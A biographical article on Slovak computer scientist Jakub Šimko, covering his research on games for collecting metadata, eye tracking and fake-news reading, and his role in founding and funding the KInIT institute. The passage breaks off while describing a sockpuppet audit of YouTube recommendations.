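# The career and research of Jakub Šimko

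## Who is Jakub Šimko, and what was his doctorate about?

Jakub Šimko, born in 1986, is a Slovak computer scientist who studies how people behave on the web and how computers can use human judgement. He leads the Web and User Data Processing team (WUDAP) at the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies (KInIT), an independent non-profit research institute in Bratislava. He helped found the institute in 2020, after fifteen years as a student, researcher and teacher at the city's technical university. His staff profile, KInIT's *Jakub Šimko*, lists text generation, user modelling, social media auditing and countering false information among his research areas. It lists human computation, the subject of his doctorate, as mostly a past research area.

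Jakub Šimko is easy to confuse in a bibliography with Marián Šimko, who works at the same institute. Marián is KInIT's deputy director and heads its natural language processing team, according to KInIT's *Meet Marián Šimko*. Both took doctorates under Mária Bieliková, and both won the university rector's award. Her profile, KInIT's *Mária Bieliková*, lists Marián's thesis, on building subject models for web-based learning, in 2012 and Jakub's in 2013. They have also published together (the computer science bibliography dblp's *Jakub Simko* lists a joint paper from 2013), so some references name both.

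### Studies in Bratislava

Jakub Šimko earned all his degrees at the Faculty of Informatics and Information Technologies of the Slovak University of Technology in Bratislava (FIIT STU). FIIT STU's *Habilitačné konanie*, an official record of his career to 2018, lists them. He studied informatics for a bachelor's degree from 2005 to 2008, then software engineering for an *inžinier* degree, roughly a master's, which he finished with honours and a dean's prize in 2010. He did his doctorate in software systems from 2010 to 2013.

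Mária Bieliková spent more than 30 years at the university, 15 of them as a full professor, and served as dean of the faculty. She also sat on the European Commission's high-level expert group on AI and later received a national prize as Outstanding Scientist in Slovakia, according to KInIT's *Our CEO Mária Bieliková laureate of the ESET Science Award*. From 2005 to 2020 she led the Personalized Web group (PeWe), which Šimko joined in 2008. In *Research Profile*, she describes the group's subject as web systems that adapt to their users and present information to suit each of them. Such systems need information about both the user and the content, and Šimko's thesis dealt with the content.

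He and Bieliková had worked together long before that. The programme of an April 2008 faculty conference, FIIT STU's *Informatics and Information Technologies Student Research Conference* (2008), lists her as the supervisor of a project by four students: Šimko, Michal Kompan, Marian Hönsch and Dušan Zeleník. Their software, Energy Consumption Manager, wirelessly collected readings from meters placed between each household appliance and the mains. It broke down a home's electricity use, forecast it, and let households compare their figures. According to DSL.sk's *Slovenský tím v Imagine Cupe druhý* (2008), the team, called Housekeepers, came second that July in the software design category of the Imagine Cup, Microsoft's worldwide student contest, behind an Australian entry for managing farms. Kompan, like Šimko, later joined KInIT.

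For his engineering degree, Šimko (2010) wrote *Zefektívnenie vyhľadávania prostredníctvom grafov a modelu používateľa*, on making search more efficient with graphs and a model of the user. His adviser was Michal Tvarožek, who was then finishing his own doctorate under Bieliková. That year the three of them also wrote a workshop paper on helping people find their way back to web pages they had already visited. In October 2010 they presented a search game called Little Google Game at a Czech database conference. It became the first of the three games in Šimko's doctorate.

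### The problem, and why a game might solve it

A search engine can match a query against the words on a page, but a photograph or a song has no text to match, so somebody has to supply it. Data that describe other data, such as a tag labelling a picture "beach", are called metadata. To widen a search or organise a collection, computers also need information about how terms relate to one another, for instance that "star" has something to do with "telescope". Advocates of the Semantic Web had hoped for machine-readable descriptions of this kind across the whole web, but when Šimko was writing, they did not exist on anything like the necessary scale.

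Šimko (2013) defended his thesis, *Harnessing manpower for creating semantics*, in June of that year. It starts from the trade-off behind this failure. Experts write good metadata, but paying them to cover the web would cost far too much. Automatic methods can cover it, but they make mistakes because web content is so varied and natural language so irregular. A third option, crowdsourcing, gives a task to many non-experts and relies on agreement among them for quality. It can be cheap at large scale, but it tends to do badly on specialised subjects, where few people in the crowd know the answer.

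In human computation, people solve small tasks that computers do badly, and a system combines their answers. Crowdsourcing is one way of organising this work. People can be paid to take part, but Šimko was interested in motivating them through entertainment. People who play computer games already think hard to win, without being paid. A game with a purpose ties winning to useful work, so that players produce data as a by-product.

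The best-known example was the ESP Game, which Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish designed to collect descriptions of images. Two strangers who cannot communicate see the same picture and type words, and they score only when both have typed the same one. The picture is all they have in common, so their best strategy is to describe it, and a word they agree on is very probably a good tag.

The design has weaknesses, and Šimko built much of the thesis around them. It needs two people playing at the same time, which a new game with few players cannot guarantee. More generally, a game has to score a player straight away, but if the answer is new and only a human could have produced it, the computer has nothing to check it against. Šimko treated both as cold-start problems. Players may also cheat. And a rule that rewards agreement favours whatever most people know, so a lone expert loses to a majority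 of non-experts. Šimko set out to build new games that gather metadata, including for specialised subjects with few available players, and to work out design principles that others could use in their own games.

### Little Search Game: finding related words

The renamed Little Search Game collects pairs of related terms. It exploits an ordinary feature of search engines: a minus sign before a word excludes every page containing that word. The player receives one search term and tries to get the number of results as low as possible by adding excluded words. Šimko, Tvarožek and Bieliková (2011), in *Semantics Discovery via Human Computation Games*, give "star –movie –wars –death" as a sample query. With invented page counts, a round with that query might go like this:

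1. The player gets the word "star". The search engine finds 1,000,000 pages.
2. The player adds "–movie". If 200,000 of the pages contain that word, 800,000 remain.
3. The player adds "–wars", which removes another 150,000 and leaves 650,000.
4. The player adds "–death". This removes only 20,000, because most of the pages about the Death Star went out with "wars". The count is now 630,000.
5. The game ranks the player on that final count, and its log keeps the pairs star–movie, star–wars and star–death.

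If the player had tried "–teaspoon", the count would hardly have changed, since few pages mention both stars and teaspoons. To do well, a player has to find words that often appear alongside the given one, and people do that by thinking of related things. The search engine does the scoring, so the game needs only one player and no human judge. The game then combines many players' queries into a network of terms linked by their relationships.

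Šimko put the game online for people to play in a browser. About 300 people played some 3,800 games and submitted 27,000 queries, or about seven per game. Starting from 40 task words, they tried more than 3,200 different exclusions, and the resulting network had 400 terms and 560 links. Evaluators later accepted 91% of the links as sound.

About 40% of the links were sound but had no statistical support in the collection of documents, so a program counting which words occur together would have missed them. This is a little surprising, because the game rewards players for choosing words that occur together. It probably happened because players type a word that seems related before they know how it will affect the count, and the game records the guess either way. If so, some of the game's most valuable output came from moves that did little for the player's score.

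The links record that two words are related, but not how. Šimko compared them with ConceptNet, a database of common-sense relations, and had experts label them using 23 of its relation types. Many got the vague label "conceptually related to", though a good number linked a part to its whole or a kind to a broader kind. The 91% also covers only the links that the game found, so it doesn't show how many the game missed. The experiment used 40 starting words, which was enough to show that the method could work, but not how it would perform on a whole vocabulary.

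Šimko made a variant called TermBlaster for specialised subjects and tried it on the teaching of software engineering. Its players choose their exclusions from a fixed list, and the game searches a closed set of documents on the subject.

### PexAce: scoring a player without judging the answers

PexAce collects tags for images through a card game that most Slovaks call *pexeso* and English speakers call Concentration or Memory. Cards lie face down, usually in a ten-by-ten grid, and every picture appears on two of them. The player turns over two at a time, looking for pairs, and loses points for each failed attempt. Šimko added one rule that lets the player write a note about a picture and reread it later without penalty.

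Players don't have to write notes, and their score depends only on the time taken and the number of cards turned. But remembering a hundred cards is hard, and a note helps only if it identifies the picture underneath. Someone who writes "dog on beach" will find the matching card sooner than someone who writes gibberish, so good notes raise the score indirectly. Šimko called this a scheme of "helper artifacts". It deals with the cold start because the score is exact and automatic from the first game, with no second player and no stock of known answers.

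A note may still be useful only to its writer, so the game breaks the notes into single terms and keeps a term as a tag for a picture only if at least two players have suggested it. In the experiment, 107 players played 814 games with pictures from Corel 5K, a standard collection for testing automatic image tagging. They wrote 22,176 notes on 2,792 images, and 5,723 tags remained after filtering, or about two per image.

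Measured against an existing reference set, 68% of the tags were correct. When judges decided afterwards whether each tag fitted its picture, the figure was 94%. The first method counts a good tag as wrong if the reference set's compilers happened not to list it, so 68% is probably too low. Judges who see a proposed tag next to a picture may be inclined to accept it, so 94% may be somewhat high. Both figures come from a sample of 400 images with at least five tags each. The average was about two tags per image, so players had given these images the most attention, and precision on the rest could well be lower.

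Šimko also tried the game on private photographs, where a useful tag is often the name of a friend or a party, which no stranger could supply and no program of the time could work out. He recruited eight people from two social circles. In each circle, one person chose the pictures, two played and one assessed the results. Of the players' tags, 90% were correct, and 38% of the correct ones were names, events or places specific to the circle. With eight participants, the percentages could easily have been different. The more solid finding is that the game produced such tags at all, because general crowdsourcing could not have produced them.

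### CityLights: checking tags that already exist

The third game, CityLights, is meant to remove bad entries from existing metadata. Šimko and Bieliková developed it with Peter Dulačka, whose bachelor's and master's theses Šimko supervised. The player hears a piece of music and sees several sets of tags, one of which belongs to that track in the database, while the others come from different tracks. The player bets points on one set, winning them if the choice is right and losing them if it is wrong.

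A right answer suggests that at least some of the tags in the chosen set describe the music, while a wrong one suggests that the correct set does not describe it very well. One answer is weak evidence about any single tag, so the game presents the track to other players and combines the evidence. Players can also earn a small reward by striking out tags that misled them.

The tags came from the music site Last.fm. Šimko and his colleagues took 100 tracks and, for each, 30 tags ranked roughly tenth to fortieth there, presumably because the doubtful ones rank below the most popular. In ten days people played 875 games and answered 4,933 questions, and 1,492 of the 3,000 tags came up at least once. The game's verdicts agreed with the opinion of three judges 68% of the time.

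This is the weakest result of the three. Random guessing would be right half the time if good and bad tags were about equally common, and here each tag had collected on average nearly 18 indirect signals and five direct ones. The design may partly explain the result, since a player who recognises one telling tag in a set will choose correctly whatever the other tags are like. Three judges can also easily disagree about whether a tag such as "mellow" fits a song.

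### Cheats and experts

In these games, an honest player who scores highly should also produce useful output, such as good exclusions in Little Search Game or good notes in PexAce. To catch cheats, Šimko therefore fitted a regression between players' scores and the usefulness or quantity of their output, then picked out anyone whose score was far too high for what they had produced. For example, someone who photographed the PexAce cards as they turned over would finish in very few moves and leave hardly any notes. The check runs after the games are over and does not depend on what the data mean, so in principle it would suit any game with a purpose.

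Šimko's method can also flag honest players. PexAce allows people to rely on memory alone, and a player with an exceptional memory would leave the same trace as the one with the camera, so the method can only identify suspects. This matters less for collecting data, because players who write few notes contribute few tags whether or not they cheat.

To keep the majority from outvoting experts, he tried giving better players' votes for a tag more weight. He measured skill either by the share of a player's suggestions that were correct according to a reference set or by the share that other players had confirmed. The reference-based measure worked better in his tests on the PexAce logs, but it requires a set of correct answers, which is what such games are meant to produce. The measure based on agreement is always available, but it lowers an expert's score for offering a correct word that nobody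 else knows. The bets in CityLights gave him another signal, since a player who stakes a lot on an answer is presumably surer of it.

Šimko received the rector's award for his doctoral studies in 2013. The following year Springer published *Semantic Acquisition Games*, a 141-page book in which Šimko and Bieliková used the three games as case studies and reviewed the wider field and its design patterns. The book is still on the reading list for a 2024/25 doctoral topic he supervises at the Brno University of Technology (FIT VUT's *Dissertation Topic*), next to a 2023 paper in which he and two colleagues tried ChatGPT instead of crowdsourcing.

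## What did he work on at the university after his doctorate?

After his doctorate, Šimko stayed at FIIT STU for another seven years as a researcher and teacher, according to KInIT. He had held a research post there since April 2011. In July 2013 he became an *odborný asistent*, roughly an assistant professor, which added regular teaching to his research. During these years he moved from games to eye tracking, which he then used to study how people read false news.

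The publication list on dblp suggests that Šimko moved from games to eye tracking around 2015. The book on games came out in 2014. In 2015 he published a paper on a game for describing short videos, his last on games before he left the university, as well as the first eye-tracking paper on the list. Of the seven papers listed for 2018 and 2019, five have eye tracking in their titles, and one of those five is his first on false news. He also worked on other topics during this period. In 2017, for instance, he and his student Zuzana Kucharíková published a crowdsourcing method for locating "visual pollution", such as cluttered outdoor advertising.

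### What an eye tracker records

Most eye trackers for computer screens shine near-infrared light, which the user cannot see, on the eyes and film them with a camera. The light leaves a small bright reflection on the cornea, the clear front of the eye. When the eye turns, the pupil moves relative to that reflection, and software calculates the direction of gaze from the offset. Before a session, the user looks at a few dots in known positions so that the software can adjust to that person's eyes. The tracker then produces screen coordinates at a rate of a few dozen to more than a thousand per second.

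The eyes jump from point to point on a page and take in detail mostly during the pauses, called fixations, which in reading usually last about a quarter of a second. Software groups the gaze coordinates from an eye tracker into fixations, and a researcher marks out areas of interest, such as a headline, and adds up the time spent in each. If a tracker takes 60 samples a second and 90 of them fall within fixations on the headline, the reader looked at it for a second and a half.

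Šimko worked on two of the technical difficulties. Gaze coordinates refer to the screen, so the same spot covers different content once a user scrolls or opens a menu. He and his student Jakub Benjamín Vrba developed a way to divide screen recordings into scenes for eye-tracking analysis. Trackers also measure the pupil, which widens with mental effort or emotion, but it widens when the screen gets darker too. A 2016 paper by Tomáš Juhaniak, Patrik Hlaváč, Róbert Móro, Šimko and Bieliková dealt with removing the effect of screen brightness.

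A harder problem is that eye tracking shows where somebody looked, but researchers have to guess why. A reader who spends ten seconds on a paragraph may find it gripping or confusing, or may be thinking about something else. The tracker also doesn't show whether the reader believed the paragraph.

Still, people often misreport their own behaviour, and eye tracking can help reveal this. In an experiment by another group, participants chose a film and gave their main reasons for the choice. *Eye Tracker in the Wild* (2015) compared those answers with the participants' eye movements and found that they behaved differently from what they reported.

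### From the crowd to the laboratory

That experiment was itself a crowdsourcing task, and Šimko also combined crowdsourcing with eye tracking at about the same time. *Gaze-tracked crowdsourcing* (Šimko and Bieliková, 2015) added eye tracking to the subject of his doctorate, an idea he had published a Slovak paper on the year before. A crowdsourcing system normally has only people's answers, and his doctoral games had to judge players from their scores and the words they typed. Gaze adds evidence about how a person arrived at an answer, for example whether someone who tagged a photograph had looked at the thing named in the tag. But every worker needs an eye tracker, which removes much of the low cost and scale that make a crowd attractive.

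A laboratory with many eye trackers solves part of this problem, since a whole group can take part at once. Šimko worked at the university's User Experience and Interaction Research Center. According to FIIT STU, he also co-wrote a series of papers on its equipment and methods, starting in 2014. The most comprehensive, *Eye-tracking en masse* (2018), covers group studies and how to run them. Šimko wrote it with six others, including Bieliková and Móro, who became one of his most frequent co-authors.

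In much of this work, Šimko tried to infer something about people from how they used a screen. With Hlaváč, Bieliková and others, he looked for signs in eye-tracking data of how skilled people were at navigating the web. With Peter Gašpar, Michal Kompan and Bieliková, he studied how people behave when an interface shows them recommended items. Kompan had been on the Imagine Cup team with him ten years earlier.

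In the same line of work, Šimko, Móro and Bieliková worked with Dereck Toker and Cristina Conati of the University of British Columbia in Canada. In a 2019 paper, they examined how a person's ability to read English affects the way they process "magazine style narrative visualizations", articles in which the text and charts tell a story together, and what this implies for adapting such articles to the reader.

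### How students and experts read false news

Šimko's best-documented study of the period used eye tracking on people reading a simulated Facebook feed. He and his colleagues presented it at the 2019 ACM Hypertext conference as *Fake News Reading on Social Media*, and a longer version appeared in a journal in 2021. Two of the co-authors, Martina Hanáková and Patrik Racsko, were Šimko's students and defended bachelor's theses in 2019 on the gaze of fake news readers.

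Programs for detecting false news had so far achieved limited success. The researchers attributed this mostly to the complexity of news and its context, and to a shortage of properly labelled data. They proposed learning from how people spot false news. If readers who are good at it behave differently from those who are bad at it, a program might be able to imitate the skilled readers.

The participants were 44 high school students. According to KInIT's *How do professionals view the veracity of articles on Facebook*, the researchers built a website that looked like Facebook and filled it with 50 articles, most of them from existing media. The articles covered 11 topics that people argue about:

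- food quality, weight loss, the pharmaceutical industry and vaccination
- migrants, Muslims in the EU, LGBT rights and right-wing extremism
- global warming, deforestation and UFOs

Every topic had both true and false articles, and articles that took opposing views. Students saw a feed of posts and could click on one to open the whole article. All the articles had the same format, and the researchers had removed the authors, sources, likes and comments, so the students had only the text to judge by.

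In *A study of fake news reading and annotating in social media context*, Šimko, Racsko and colleagues describe how the students went through the feed twice. The students first read casually, as they might at home, and then had to decide whether the articles were true. The eye tracker recorded where they looked, so the researchers could separate time spent on the feed from time spent inside the articles. They also compared the students' interest in each topic with the strength of their opinions on it.

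The students judged 58% of the true articles correctly, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Those who did better overall spent longer evaluating the content of the articles and got through fewer of them. Those who spent more time on the headlines and other text in the feed, and relied mainly on that, did worse. On most topics, students with a strong interest also had a strong opinion, but on a few, such as same-sex marriage, the two did not go together. The researchers thought that outside influences on the students' opinions might explain this.

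The study cannot quite show that reading more slowly makes people harder to fool, because it compared different students and did not tell some of them to slow down. Careful or able students may both read for longer and judge better, and students who judged fewer articles may have ended up with easier ones. The contrast between the feed and the articles is more informative than total reading time, since it suggests that extra attention to a headline is a poor substitute for opening the article.

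The researchers then repeated a similar exercise with seven professionals from journalism and fact-checking. The professionals did better than the students but still misjudged 30% of the articles. Their advantage was clearest on the true articles, which they judged correctly 79% of the time, compared with 58% for the students. If true and false articles were equally common, the professionals recognised only about 61% of the false ones.

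The professionals had good reasons for finding the false articles hard. In their work, they check the reputation of the author and publisher, treat anonymity as a strong warning sign, and look up dates, statistics and pictures on the web. The experiment allowed none of this. It also hid visual cues they said they use, such as the number of advertisements, garish colours and very large type. They had only the language to go on: loaded labels, the author's own opinions, attempts to frighten the reader and a lack of facts. They found it especially hard to judge articles that mixed a little falsehood into true material, or that combined several sources and then misread them. They also had trouble with articles that took no clear position and left readers to draw their own conclusion.

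These results therefore apply to judging an article by its text alone, whereas people on Facebook can also see who posted it and which site it came from. The participants also came from a narrow age group and knew they were in an experiment. Seven professionals are too few for a reliable percentage, and Šimko and colleagues describe that part as a qualitative study. It is probably more useful for its account of what experts look for and what information they miss when they don't have it. The team also published the dataset for others to analyse.

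The study did not produce a working detector of false articles; its clearest gaze finding distinguishes good readers from bad ones. Computer scientists in Denmark came closer to one. The University of Copenhagen's *New study* reports that they found people's eyes linger less on false headlines and used the difference to build an algorithm that predicts whether a headline is false. They hoped to repeat the measurement with ordinary webcams and phone cameras, which would require readers to let a news site track their eyes.

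### Projects on harmful content

Šimko had started on the subject before the 2019 paper. KInIT lists three projects of his that ran from 2018 to 2020, and two of them concerned harmful content online. Bieliková led one, on detecting misinformation about healthcare, in collaboration with Sarit Kraus, a professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel. Pavol Návrat led the other, on recognising antisocial behaviour in online communities, with Comenius University in Bratislava and the Technical University of Košice as partners. The third project, led by Kompan, was closer to Šimko's earlier work and aimed to model and predict how people behave on the web so that sites could adapt to them.

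### Teaching

Most of Šimko's teaching was in software engineering and software project management. He lectured in one course, Methods of Engineering Work, from the 2016/17 academic year. In the others he taught the practical classes, which at various times covered object-oriented programming, software modelling and the principles of software engineering. He also taught on the team project course throughout the period. According to FIIT STU, by 2018 he had led five student teams in competitions, and they had won eight international and three national awards.

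In 2017 he published a 218-page textbook, *Softvérové inžinierstvo v otázkach a odpovediach* (software engineering in questions and answers), with Marián Šimko and Bieliková. He wrote half of it. The format resembles "classsourcing", a method the three of them had developed with two colleagues in 2013, in which a class of students acts as the crowd and checks question-and-answer study material. Jakub Šimko has also made more than 50 educational videos, including lectures and tutorials, and KInIT mentions several series of them on YouTube.

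By 2018 he had supervised 27 bachelor's and 15 master's theses to completion, and five of them had led to publications in the university's two higher categories. The subjects in KInIT's selection of his students' theses changed along with his own:

| Defended | Typical subjects |
|---|---|
| 2012–2016 | Games for collecting metadata; crowdsourced answers in an education system |
| 2017–2018 | Gaze tracking in human computation; testing usability with eye tracking; inferring a user's characteristics from gaze |
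| 2019–2020 | The gaze of fake news readers; detecting fake news from readers' behaviour; a tool for labelling false information |

Two later master's students, Viliam Schrojf and Marek Krátky, worked on games with a purpose about online fake news, which combined the subject of Šimko's doctorate with his newest one.

### Associate professor

Sources differ on his academic title. His current profile at KInIT lists none. His staff page at the Brno University of Technology (VUT) and an invitation to a lecture in April 2026, Jazykovedný ústav Ľ. Štúra's *Rola umelej inteligencie pri šírení dezinformácií* (2026), both use "Doc.", short for *docent*, a rank usually translated as associate professor.

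Šimko applied for habilitation in September 2018. This is a further qualification after the doctorate, involving a thesis, a public lecture and a defence, through which a Slovak academic becomes a docent. He gave his lecture and defended his thesis on 21 February 2019. The reviewers came from three other universities, in Košice, Žilina and Bratislava. The rector awarded him the title with effect from 22 May 2019, according to FIIT STU.

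His habilitation thesis was *Automatic Assessment of User Performance in Digital Environments* (2019). The title describes much of his work since his doctorate, when he tried to identify expert players from their game logs. His work on web navigation skills and his comparison of better and worse readers of false news had a similar aim. A dispute at the faculty ended his time there in 2020.

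## How did he come to co-found KInIT, and what is his role there?

Šimko moved to KInIT in 2020, after a dispute over the running of FIIT STU in which Bieliková lost her job and many of her colleagues left. Ivan Kotuliak, who had stood against her for dean and succeeded her, dismissed her on 9 January. After protests and a petition he proposed to take her back, but she refused because, she said, "the faculty has a problem with democracy" (The Slovak Spectator, 2020). By the end of January, 31 employees were demanding Kotuliak's resignation and threatening to strike when the semester began in February. Staff began a strike in early March but called it off because of the pandemic.

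Besides the dismissal, the strikers objected that Kotuliak had hired many new employees before elections to the faculty's academic senate, which increased the number of voters. In a press release that July, FIIT STU (2020) defended both decisions as within a dean's powers. The management said that a law firm had checked the grounds for the dismissal, and that both candidates for dean had promised to take on staff. It added that Bieliková herself had hired six people while the senate was not functioning. The management was mostly arguing that the dean had acted lawfully, but his critics were also complaining about democracy at the faculty.

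On 23 June a group of academics told students in an open letter that they were leaving. They wrote that they could not keep their moral integrity under the current conditions and did not feel enough support within the university. The Slovak Spectator counted 26 of them. Botiková counted 25 in a public radio report, *Top IT faculty in staff crisis*, and said they included two thirds of the faculty's professors and associate professors.

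The management described a much smaller loss. In FIIT STU's *Stanovisko vedenia fakulty k výpovediam zamestnancov* (2020), issued the same day, it said it had received three resignations so far, and that ten people had announced their departure a year earlier but then changed their minds. In July, it counted 29 employees whose fixed-term contracts had ended on 30 June, of whom 15 left and 14 stayed. Both sets of figures can be right, since the management was counting only contracts that ended on that date and some of the others were resigning from the end of August. Not everyone left by choice, because the management had declined to renew six full-time contracts. The university's rector proposed removing Kotuliak, but the university senate voted in July to keep him.

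It is unclear whether Jakub Šimko signed the letter. In KInIT's *Meet Jakub Šimko*, he discusses the money and organisation involved in starting the institute but doesn't mention the dispute. Marián Šimko is more direct about the connection. He told KInIT in an interview for the same series that the team had "lost its institutional backing" and had to convince companies that it was still viable.

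### Companies and researchers

Michaela Benedigová, who runs the communications agency Seesame, had taught at the faculty and helped Bieliková deal with the press during the dispute. She recalls that they began discussing what Bieliková might do next, and that the idea of a private institute came out of that period. Bieliková then took it to companies. According to recollections KInIT collected for its fifth anniversary, the cybersecurity firm ESET agreed after one presentation to its directors and owner, and Tatra banka, a large Slovak bank, called her back within 24 hours. The researchers needed persuading too. Marián Šimko says some were so disheartened that they were thinking of giving up science.

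Five companies financed the launch: ESET, Tatra banka, Seesame, the software company Softec and the biometric identification company Innovatrics. In Innovatrics' launch announcement, *Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies, an International Private Research Lab*, Bieliková said she wanted to help young people build careers in Slovakia. The founders named the institute after Wolfgang von Kempelen, an eighteenth-century inventor from Bratislava who built a speaking machine. They chose the name over alternatives such as IIIT and KICIT during an online call.

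KInIT became a legal entity on 9 September 2020 and started work on 1 October. It is an association of legal entities, a Slovak legal form that has members but no owners, and it can spend any surplus only on its own activities. Jakubek & Partners' *Verifikačný dokument* (2023), a law firm's filing for a public register, lists four of the five companies as founders, omitting Softec. It lists no researchers as founders, so Šimko is a co-founder in the sense that he helped start the institute, and KInIT calls him one.

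He remembers KInIT starting with about 25 people. They had to choose a chief operating officer, form research teams and decide how the teams would meet and keep records. They did nearly all of this online because of the pandemic. He thinks working remotely may have made it easier to write grant proposals, since people at home could fit in more meetings and the foreign partners were working remotely too.

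### From donations to grants

The biggest problem, in Šimko's view, was how to pay for the institute once the companies' initial money ran out. The long-term plan was to draw about a third of income from donors, a third from grants and a third from work for industry. Peter Morávek, the head of Softec, recalls Bieliková telling him that an institute in Germany had needed 15 to 20 years to get near such a balance. KInIT's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) shows how the shares changed:

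| Year | Basic funding, mainly donations | Grants | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 91.6% | 0.6% | 7.8% |
| 2022 | 75.8% | 11.8% | 12.4% |
| 2023 | 49.2% | 33.8% | 17.0% |
| 2024 | 40.5% | 41.2% | 18.3% |
| 2025 | 24.4% | 58.7% | 16.9% |

Over the same period the institute grew from the equivalent of 24 full-time staff to nearly 97. Donations therefore make up a smaller share of a much larger budget, and grants account for most of the growth. Income from industry is still well short of a third.

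Šimko worked mostly on the grants. He had never written proposals on such a scale, but he says he had more time for it than ever before, because the new institute had no running projects. The first chance came that autumn, when the European Union was inviting bids for regional hubs of the European Digital Media Observatory, a network of researchers and fact-checkers who deal with disinformation. No other large European call was open to them, so Šimko, Bieliková, Kompan, Móro and their colleague Ivan Srba spent an intense month on this one. They had little experience of such calls and read all the guidelines carefully.

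The bid won, and the Central European Digital Media Observatory (CEDMO) began in 2021. It supports fact-checking, media literacy and the analysis of disinformation in the region. KInIT was a partner, not the coordinator, though Šimko says the institute contributed quite significantly to the proposal. He has worked on both CEDMO and its successor, CEDMO 2.0, which started in 2024.

With no further calls open, the team went back to research and audited YouTube's recommendations. The next three grants came almost together, each of them larger than CEDMO, and a fourth came later. All four were from Horizon Europe, the European Union's main research funding programme for 2021 to 2027:

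- vera.ai developed tools to help journalists and fact-checkers verify online content. Šimko was one of the KInIT researchers on it.
- VIGILANT developed tools for police forces that investigate disinformation linked to crime. He worked on this project as well.
- DisAI strengthened KInIT's own language-processing research through cooperation with institutes in Germany and Greece and the University of Copenhagen. KInIT coordinated it. Šimko counts it among the team's early successes in winning grants, but his staff profile does not include it among the projects he supervised or took part in.
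- AI4Europe, the later one, supported a shared European platform where researchers can find AI tools, services and experts. It is also missing from his profile, so his part may have been limited to helping KInIT get the grant.

All four began in 2022 and ended in 2025. Two more projects on his profile started in 2023. AI-CODE develops generative AI tools for media professionals, and ExU built models for analysing disinformation in many languages. He also works on AI-Auditology, a social media auditing project funded by Slovakia's recovery plan.

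Šimko describes learning to plan for the budget gap that opens when several projects end together. He looks at how many projects are running and when each will finish, then works out how many new ones the institute has to win this year and next to keep its people employed. That number depends heavily on the success rate of proposals, which he puts at roughly 25% for KInIT in Horizon Europe, against a typical 14%.

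These are round figures from an interview, based on a small number of proposals. According to KInIT's *Annual Report 2023* (2026), the institute prepared 11 proposals for Horizon Europe that year, and at that pace the difference is about one extra grant a year. KInIT can also choose which European bids to join, because by 2023 it was receiving more invitations than it could accept. Even so, it had no record of its own when it started, and one might have expected it to do worse than average. Marián Šimko says he stopped thinking it was luck after the third or fourth grant.

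### lorAI

The largest grant is for lorAI, short for Low Resource AI. A low-resource language or task is one with little training data, and the project also covers work with few labelled examples or little computing power. Slovak is a low-resource language because there is much less Slovak text to learn from than English text. The planned research includes language models for Slovak, better fact-checking, social media auditing and more efficient use of energy from sustainable sources.

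The lorAI project is meant to change KInIT itself, whereas most of the institute's other European grants pay for work on a particular problem. Its funding comes from Teaming for Excellence, a Horizon Europe scheme that sets up centres of excellence in countries that have so far taken a smaller part in European research. Each new centre works with established institutes abroad, which for KInIT are the German Research Centre for Artificial Intelligence, the ADAPT Centre at Trinity College Dublin and the Greek research centre CERTH. The official project description, CORDIS's *Establishing a Centre of Excellence for low-resource AI in Slovakia*, sets out ten programmes of activity meant to develop staff, improve research and pass the results on to industry.

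Šimko, Bieliková and Kompan were the *lorAI* proposal's principal authors. The two-stage competition took about two years. KInIT reached the second stage in 2023 and won in 2024. The project runs from 1 March 2025 to 28 February 2031, according to the *lorAI* page of CERTAIN, a research centre for trusted AI.

KInIT's *lorAI* describes the project as the largest European AI project that a Slovak institution has coordinated, and says Slovakia will receive €10.9 million from the European Research Executive Agency over the six years. That is about €1.8 million a year for an institute whose total costs in 2023 were €2.4 million. The Slovak education ministry provides the national co-financing that the scheme requires, and ESET has committed another €3 million (ESET, 2025). ESET puts the agency's contribution at €14 million, which probably includes the foreign partners' share.

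KInIT spent much of the first year on administration. It mapped its existing processes, looked for gaps with its partners' help, and began sending researchers, managers and operations staff to other institutes to learn from them. This work is close to what Šimko regards as the institute's main difficulty. He says that an organisation of 100 people needs different procedures from the one he helped to start, and that people usually fix a procedure only "when it begins to hurt".

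Morávek warns that KInIT will have to cope with the end of a large project such as lorAI without destabilising the whole organisation. Martin Kubík of Tatra banka thinks the institute has yet to show that it can replace a share of its grants every year without strain. Šimko is optimistic and says lorAI gives the institute a longer period to consolidate, but that it must remain careful about money.

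### His posts in 2026

Šimko's job title is "Lead and Researcher". He heads WUDAP, which develops methods for processing content from the web and social media and for modelling their users. He also helps run the internship and mentoring programmes. KInIT set up its doctoral programme with the Brno University of Technology, where the first students enrolled in September 2021. Ján Čegiň, Šimko's first doctoral student, defended his thesis in 2025. He was one of the programme's first three graduates and is now a researcher at KInIT.

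Šimko sits on two boards that help run the institute. His staff profile lists him as a member of the executive board, which is probably an internal management group, because the statutes in 2023 provided for a members' meeting, a board of trustees, a director general and a deputy, but no executive board. KInIT says that he takes part in the institute's development through his work on the two boards, and gives the lorAI proposal as the example.

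The board of trustees has more formal power. It approves the institute's plans and can change its statutes. It also elects the director general and the deputy from among its own members, and supervises both. The founding companies elect the board's seven members, at least a fifth of whom must represent the staff. Šimko joined the board in September 2023, when Daniela Chudá, another KInIT researcher, left. He therefore helps oversee Bieliková, the director general and his former doctoral supervisor. She also sits on the board, as does Marián Šimko.

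The other four members come from the companies and have a majority if they vote together. Richard Marko of ESET chairs the board and Kubík is his deputy. According to KInIT's current list, Morávek has joined and Benedigová has left since the 2025 annual report, while Šimko has kept his seat.

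## What has he studied at KInIT, and what does he say about it?

Šimko's team took up an audit of YouTube after its first grant bid. The resulting paper won the best paper award at RecSys 2021, a leading conference on recommender systems. He told KInIT that it was his first full paper accepted at a conference of that rank. He is the third of the paper's ten authors, after Matúš Tomlein and Branislav Pecher. The others include Ivan Srba, Móro, Kompan and Bieliková.

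In an algorithmic audit, researchers test a system from outside by feeding it controlled behaviour and recording its responses. In *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube*, Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues (2021) used sockpuppets, automated accounts that imitate users, because real volunteers' own preferences make it hard to separate what the platform did from what the person chose. Earlier audits had studied how users get into a misinformation filter bubble, where false content dominates a platform's recommendations to them. The KInIT team also wanted to know how a user could get out.

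### How the bots watched YouTube

The audit ran from 2 to 31 March 2021 and covered five conspiracy theories: that the US authorities were behind the 9/11 attacks or knew of them, that NASA staged the moon landing, that aircraft trails contain dangerous chemicals, that the Earth is flat, and that vaccines cause diseases such as autism. For each topic the researchers collected 40 popular videos promoting the theory and 40 debunking it. Each bot then went through four steps:

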